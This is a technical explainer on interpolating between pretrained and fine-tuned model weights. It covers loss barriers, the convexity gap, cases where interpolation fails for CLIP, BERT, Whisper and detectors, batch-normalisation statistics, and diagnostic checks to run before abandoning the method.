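Wortsman and colleagues produced an error barrier between two fine-tuned models by raising the learning rate of one. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 twice from the same zero-shot weights and measured the error across the plane through all three models. One run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. When the other run used the same rate or a tenth of it, the error formed a basin whose lowest point was not at any of the three models. When the other run used ten times the rate, the error rose along the line between the two fine-tuned models.

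The safe learning rate depends on the optimiser. With AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, 10⁻⁴ was too high, while with plain SGD the researchers used 0.1. Other settings matter too. Some of the ViT-G runs used one of two variants of sharpness-aware minimisation. The greedy soup included runs with one variant, but adding runs with the other caused a large drop in held-out accuracy.

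Barriers can also appear with ordinary settings. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. They then tested the models on sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Some models got many of these right, while others mostly judged by the shared words.

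Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on this test and interpolated between pairs of them. Models within each group were well connected, but large barriers separated the groups, even in the loss on ordinary examples. Models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions also fell into separate groups, which differed in how they handled reordered words. A barrier can therefore indicate that two models have learned different rules, even if they do about equally well on the reference data.

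These barriers lie between pairs of fine-tuned models that each started with a different random final layer. In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned model starts exactly at the other endpoint, so barriers may be less common. They may also be harder to see, because the pretrained model's high loss can hide a bump further along the path. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at α = 0, 0.6 at 0.5, 0.7 at 0.75 and 0.4 at 1. A straight line between the endpoint losses is at 0.8 when α = 0.75, above the actual loss, so the path seems to have no barrier. But the loss at α = 0.75 is 0.2 above a straight line between the losses at α = 0.5 and α = 1.

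Juneja and colleagues defined a measure that detects such bumps, the convexity gap. Let θ(a) be the weights at α = a, and let BH(θ(a), θ(b)) be the most by which the loss between two points exceeds the straight line joining their losses. The convexity gap is

CG(θ0, θ1) = max BH(θ(a), θ(b)), over all a and b from 0 to 1.

In the example, BH for the whole path is zero, but the convexity gap is at least 0.2.

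Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily bring separated models closer together. When Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question models through training, those near the edge of the weaker group sometimes moved towards the better one, but those near the weaker group's centre became more firmly separated. Interpolation can work with reinforcement learning, and WARP used it successfully between rounds of training a language model. The failure in *LEMUR* involved robot policies that shared only their initial weights.

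### When the fine-tuned model has already kept its robustness

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) changes the fine-tuning process. In each training image, the method replaces the patches that matter most for the label, usually the main object, with patches from another image. The network learns to classify the original image as usual, while a penalty keeps its embedding of the altered image close to the pretrained model's. This discourages the network from, for example, recognising a butterfly by the flowers around it. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

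| Model | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, interpolated at α = 0.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Masked-image fine-tuning | 77.5 | 53.1 |

Interpolating the last model with the zero-shot weights raised accuracy under shift only when α was close to 1, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy. The usual α of 0.5 was not near the best value.

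Xiao and colleagues suggest that the new weights may have left the basin that contains the pretrained model and most ordinary fine-tuned ones. A simpler explanation requires no barrier between the models. The masked-image model already beats the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets, so the zero-shot model may have little left to contribute. If averaging the two models' outputs improved accuracy and averaging their weights did not, a barrier would be more likely.

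A related experiment suggests that the zero-shot model could still improve the fine-tuned one. Xiao and colleagues used an ordinary interpolated model as a second teacher during masked-image fine-tuning, training the network to imitate its predictions as well. This improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but the gain was too small to settle the question.

Fine-tuning also did little damage for interpolation to repair in a study of Turkish speech recognition. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 875 hours of Turkish audio, then interpolated between the fine-tuned and original weights at five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main test, the error rate rose steadily as the weights moved towards the original model, so the fine-tuned model did best.

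The main test used recordings from one of the sources of the training data, so it provides little evidence about distribution shift. On a more independent test, of people reading sentences aloud, the original model got 8.26% of words wrong and the fine-tuned model 8.34%. Interpolating with α = 0.7, the best value in the sweep, gave an error rate of 8.32%. Fine-tuning had reduced accuracy only slightly on this test, and interpolation made little difference. Averaging three checkpoints from the fine-tuning run gave 8.16%, but the difference from the original model was within the margin of error.

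Whether fine-tuning does damage can depend on the model. In a controlled experiment with Kazakh speech, Gündüz fine-tuned two kinds of speech recogniser on the same recordings and tested them on speech from outside that set. The error rate rose by 2.23 points for one and fell by 3.46 for the other. Training for longer doesn't always add to the damage. Training on the Turkish data for about three times as many steps changed the error rate on the read sentences by only 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant.

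### When the pretrained model can't do the task

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested interpolation on Camelyon, a set of tissue images labelled as tumour or normal. The shifted images come from a different hospital. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on all 302,436 training images, and average accuracy after fine-tuning on samples of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000.

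| α | All data, reference | All data, new hospital | Samples, reference | Samples, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

With all the data, interpolating halfway lowers accuracy by almost 24 points on both the reference images and those from the new hospital. With the smaller samples, the result is even worse than choosing between the two models by coin flip, which would give 70.8% on the reference images and 69.6% on the new hospital's. Interpolation did at least as well as this kind of random mixture for CLIP on ImageNet and its distribution shifts, but it does much worse here.

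This doesn't necessarily mean there is a barrier. A two-class model can score 50% by giving the same answer to every image. Suppose a positive score means "tumour". The fine-tuned model gives a tumour image +2 and a normal image −2, while the zero-shot model gives both +3. The averages are 2.5 and 0.5, so the combined model labels both images as tumours. Averaging the two models' outputs would cause the same mistake, so combining the weights more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

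Singh and colleagues used reference data to choose α from 0, 0.5 and 1, and selected 1. The Camelyon result they list for WiSE-FT with CLIP therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't try values between 0.5 and 1, so mixing in a small share of the pretrained weights might still have helped.

Interpolation can help even when the pretrained model is weak. On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP averaged only 9.7% accuracy per species on reference data and 16.8% at new cameras, though guessing among the 182 species would give about 0.5%. Interpolating CLIP at α = 0.5 was the only method in the study that improved robustness on this dataset with every amount of training data. The zero-shot model's answers need to contain useful information, which one can check by comparing its accuracy with chance and seeing whether it favours one class.

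Some pretrained models have no classifier for the task at all. Singh and colleagues studied one such model, MSN, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. They worked around this as follows:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train a new final layer on the task (a linear probe).
2. Use the frozen network with this layer as θ0.
3. Fine-tune all the weights from there to get θ1.
4. Interpolate between the two.

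With all the training data, interpolating halfway lowered accuracy under shift by 0.3 points on the ImageNet shifts and 5.7 points on iWildCam, compared with the fine-tuned model. It raised accuracy by 5.2 points on Camelyon, so the workaround helped on the tumour images, where CLIP's own zero-shot classifier was no use. But the final layer in θ0 now comes from the same labelled data as the fine-tuned model, so both endpoints may depend on the same misleading cues.

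The pretraining data can also limit the gains from averaging. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two ViT-B/32 networks five times each, changing only the random seed. One was CLIP, and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied set of labelled images. Both soups and output ensembles helped CLIP more. Output ensembles don't average weights, so a barrier between the weights is unlikely to be the main reason the ImageNet-22k model gained less.

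### When both models share a flaw

Interpolation can reduce a misleading cue's influence only if one endpoint relies on it less than the other. In the earlier sheep classifier, grass had a weight of 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.8 after it. No α between 0 and 1 brings that weight below 0.2. If the weight had been 0.8 both before and after fine-tuning, it would be 0.8 in every interpolated model.

One of Gündüz's earlier models, trained mostly on podcasts, led a public leaderboard but did worse than the original Whisper model on read sentences with added noise and compression. Gündüz then trained it further on distorted audio to make a second model, and averaged the weights of the two. The table gives error rates over 20 acoustic conditions.

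| Model | Words wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Whisper model | 10.92 |
| First fine-tuned model | 13.49 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 13.11 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 13.13 |

Averaging the two models did no better than the second model alone because both had lost some of the same ability. The pretrained model still had that ability, so moving towards its weights would have been more promising. If the pretrained model already has a flaw, however, there may be no better endpoint to move towards.

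Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of BERT models that both relied on word overlap. Loss on the difficult sentences decreased partway between the two models, but accuracy didn't consistently rise. The averaged models may simply have been less confident in their wrong answers, which is a reason to plot accuracy as well as loss.

Some of CLIP's flaws come from pretraining. For example, it can mistake a cat for a dog when a note in the picture says "dog". Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs does little to correct this, so interpolating between the two models probably won't fix it. Ilharco and colleagues fixed much of it, but they needed training images with misleading text. Fixing a flaw that both models share generally requires new data or a different model, and a test set that exposes the flaw.

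### Statistics that are not weights

Many networks contain numbers that training records rather than optimises. Batch normalisation, for example, stores a running mean m and variance v for each feature x, and rescales the feature to

(x − m)/√v.

These statistics depend on the weights of earlier layers, but averaging two models' statistics doesn't generally give the right statistics for a model with their averaged weights. Suppose a feature is wz, where the input z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With w = 1 in one model and w = 3 in the other, the variances are 1 and 9, which average to 5. But the averaged weight is 2, so the true variance is 4. In a deep network, many such errors can add up. Vision transformers such as CLIP's usually avoid this problem because they use layer normalisation, which calculates new statistics for every input.

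The obvious correction, recomputing the statistics on the fine-tuning data as stochastic weight averaging does, can undo part of the benefit of interpolation. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) found this in *Losing the name before the box*, where they fine-tuned object detectors on datasets of 247 images and measured how often the detectors still put a box on objects that the new datasets don't name. For Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 95.1% to 85.1% with one dataset and 78.7% with another, even though the detector had improved on its new task.

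Bui and colleagues tested three kinds of detector and two datasets. Interpolating both the weights and the normalisation statistics with α = 0.75 raised coverage of other objects in every test and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.5 points. With one of these detectors, they treated the weights and the statistics separately, and concluded that interpolation recovers coverage through the statistics. Recomputing the statistics on the new dataset gave about the same accuracy on the new task as interpolating them, but coverage of other objects was 2.2 to 4.8 points lower. On one of the two datasets, recomputing them was worse than keeping the fine-tuned statistics.

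The best statistics therefore depend on what the model should retain. Statistics recomputed on the fine-tuning data suit that data, while interpolated ones also keep some information about the pretraining data. Freezing a layer's weights doesn't necessarily freeze its statistics. Bui and colleagues found that an early version of their code had been updating the statistics of every supposedly frozen layer.

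### Checks to run before giving up

It's best to start by testing the whole path, for example from α = 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, because a single test at α = 0.5 can be misleading, as it was with BASIC-L. The results at α = 0 and α = 1 must match the original models exactly. If they don't, the code is probably matching or loading the weights incorrectly.

The test data should include examples from an independent source. Gündüz used 120 clips from sources related to the training data to choose between models. On those clips, one fine-tuned model had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for the original. On independent recordings with 20 acoustic conditions, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, with an error rate of 12.2% compared with 10.9%. A larger sample from the same source may not reveal the problem, because it can lack the same kinds of speech that the smaller sample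 lacked.

If the network uses batch normalisation, the next step, which requires no training, is to compare interpolated statistics with recomputed ones, on both the fine-tuning data and the independent data. A large improvement from either choice means that the averaged weights were usable and the statistics caused the problem.

Finally, one can calibrate the two original models, average their outputs on the same images and compare this ensemble with the interpolated model.

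| Output ensemble | Interpolated weights | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both models | Much worse than the ensemble | A barrier, or unsuitable statistics | Other statistics, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint |
| Beats neither model | Beat neither model | One model adds little, or both share a flaw | A different endpoint or new training data |
| Beats both models | About as good as the ensemble | Interpolation works | Tune α |

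If fine-tuning changed only the final linear layer, averaging the weights is equivalent to ensembling the two models by averaging their logits, so any failure must come from the pretrained and fine-tuned models rather than from interpolation. If the ensemble works but the weight average doesn't, one can keep using the ensemble or distil it into a single network.
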